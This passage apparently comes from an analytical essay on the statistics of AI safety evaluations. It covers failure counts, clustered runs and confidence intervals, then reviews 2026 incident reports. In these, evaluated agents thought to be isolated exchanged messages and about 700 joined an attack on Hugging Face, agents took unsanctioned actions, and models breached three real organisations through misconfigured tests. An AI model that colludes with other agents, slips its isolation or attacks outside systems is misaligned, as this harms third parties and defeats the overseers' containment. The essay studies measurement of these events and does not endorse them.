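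Dividing the four flagged prompts by the 1,640 responses, five to each prompt, would be a mistake. It would give an upper limit of about 0.6 percent, a fifth of the correct limit for prompts. That figure would also be wrong as a limit for responses, for two reasons. There were at least five bad responses, since about half of the five responses to one flagged prompt went wrong. Clustering also makes the 1,640 responses equivalent to somewhere between 328 and 1,640 independent trials.

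Developers' figures from 2026 are clearer about the unit. OpenAI's card for Astra, for example, reports misbehaviour in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. The correlation between runs is harder to work out. If the runs were independent, they put the failure rate on that task between about 0.10 and 0.27 percent. But because all the runs used the same task, they amount to a single cluster for a claim about research tasks in general, and more runs of that task would not change this.

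A 3.1 percent failure rate across more than 1,800 sandbox scenarios means nearly 60 failures. Each could reflect a different weakness, or all could come from one weakness that appeared in many variants of the same scenario. The confidence interval and the right repair depend on which is true, so developers would help readers most by publishing the number of distinct scenario designs alongside the number of scenarios.

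### Three incident reports

Incident reports describe failures in detail but often give little information about how many similar occasions passed without one. They are therefore much better evidence of what a system can do than of how often it does it. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio of a reproduced failure, for "the system can do this" against "it can't", as 1/ε, where ε is the probability of a false finding. If that probability is 1 percent, the ratio is 100.

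In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The 1,200 agents were in contact, so one agent's decision could influence the rest, and the whole episode is closer to one trial than to 1,200. Treating each agent as a separate trial would mistakenly give a failure rate of 58 percent (700 of 1,200), with a confidence interval only six percentage points wide. For the same reason, the roughly 500 agents that stayed out don't count as 500 independent passes. The figure of 700 does measure how far the behaviour spread once it had begun, which matters for the harm a single failure can do.

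The same error would have been harder to notice if nothing had gone wrong. An evaluator who believed the agents were isolated could have reported 1,200 clean runs and an upper limit of 0.25 percent on the failure rate. Treating those runs as a single trial would have given a limit of 95 percent, which is almost no information. Independence between agents depends on the test setup, so evaluators have to check it before relying on it.

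The incident refutes the claims that OpenAI's agents never attack outside systems during an evaluation and that these agents were isolated. It doesn't refute a claim that such attacks are rare, because calculating a rate also requires the number of comparable evaluations. It also doesn't show how often one of these agents would attack when it has no other agents to communicate with, or when it is working for an ordinary customer.

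The UK AI Security Institute's report has a smaller version of the same counting problem. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 runs. Dividing 19 by 122 gives nearly 16 actions per 100 runs, which readers could easily mistake for the share of runs that failed. That share is 8.2 percent, with a confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent.

The 19 actions were also clustered in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been spread at random, they would have affected about 18 runs, and a number as low as 10 would have been very unlikely. An agent that has taken one unsanctioned action in a run therefore seems more likely to take another, either because of something about the run or because the first action led to the second. The runs may also have been correlated, for instance if most of the ten came from one scenario, and the interval would then be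 too narrow.

One of these actions is enough to refute "never" for the agents and conditions in the report. Ten affected runs out of 122 also make "fewer than 1 run in 100" untenable under those conditions. At a rate of 1 in 100, fewer than one in a million sets of 122 independent runs would include ten or more affected runs. The result is consistent with "fewer than 1 run in 5". Without evidence linking the 122 runs to ordinary use, the result doesn't establish whether any of these claims is true there.

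Anthropic's report, also from July 2026, describes how its models breached three real organisations during evaluations. The company traced the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. A single set-up error can affect every run that uses that set-up. If these runs shared one, the three breaches amount to fewer than three independent observations of how well Anthropic configures its tests.

The breaches may be more informative about the models, because a misconfiguration creates an opening but the model still has to act on it. Correcting the configuration closes that opening without changing how a model would respond to another. The breaches refute the claims that Anthropic's evaluations always contain its models and that the models never break into real systems. They don't show whether the models would break into real systems in a correctly configured product, where the opening might not exist.

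Estimating that tendency requires the number of runs in which the opening existed. Three breaches would mean that the models nearly always used the opening if there were four such runs, but almost never if there were 4,000.
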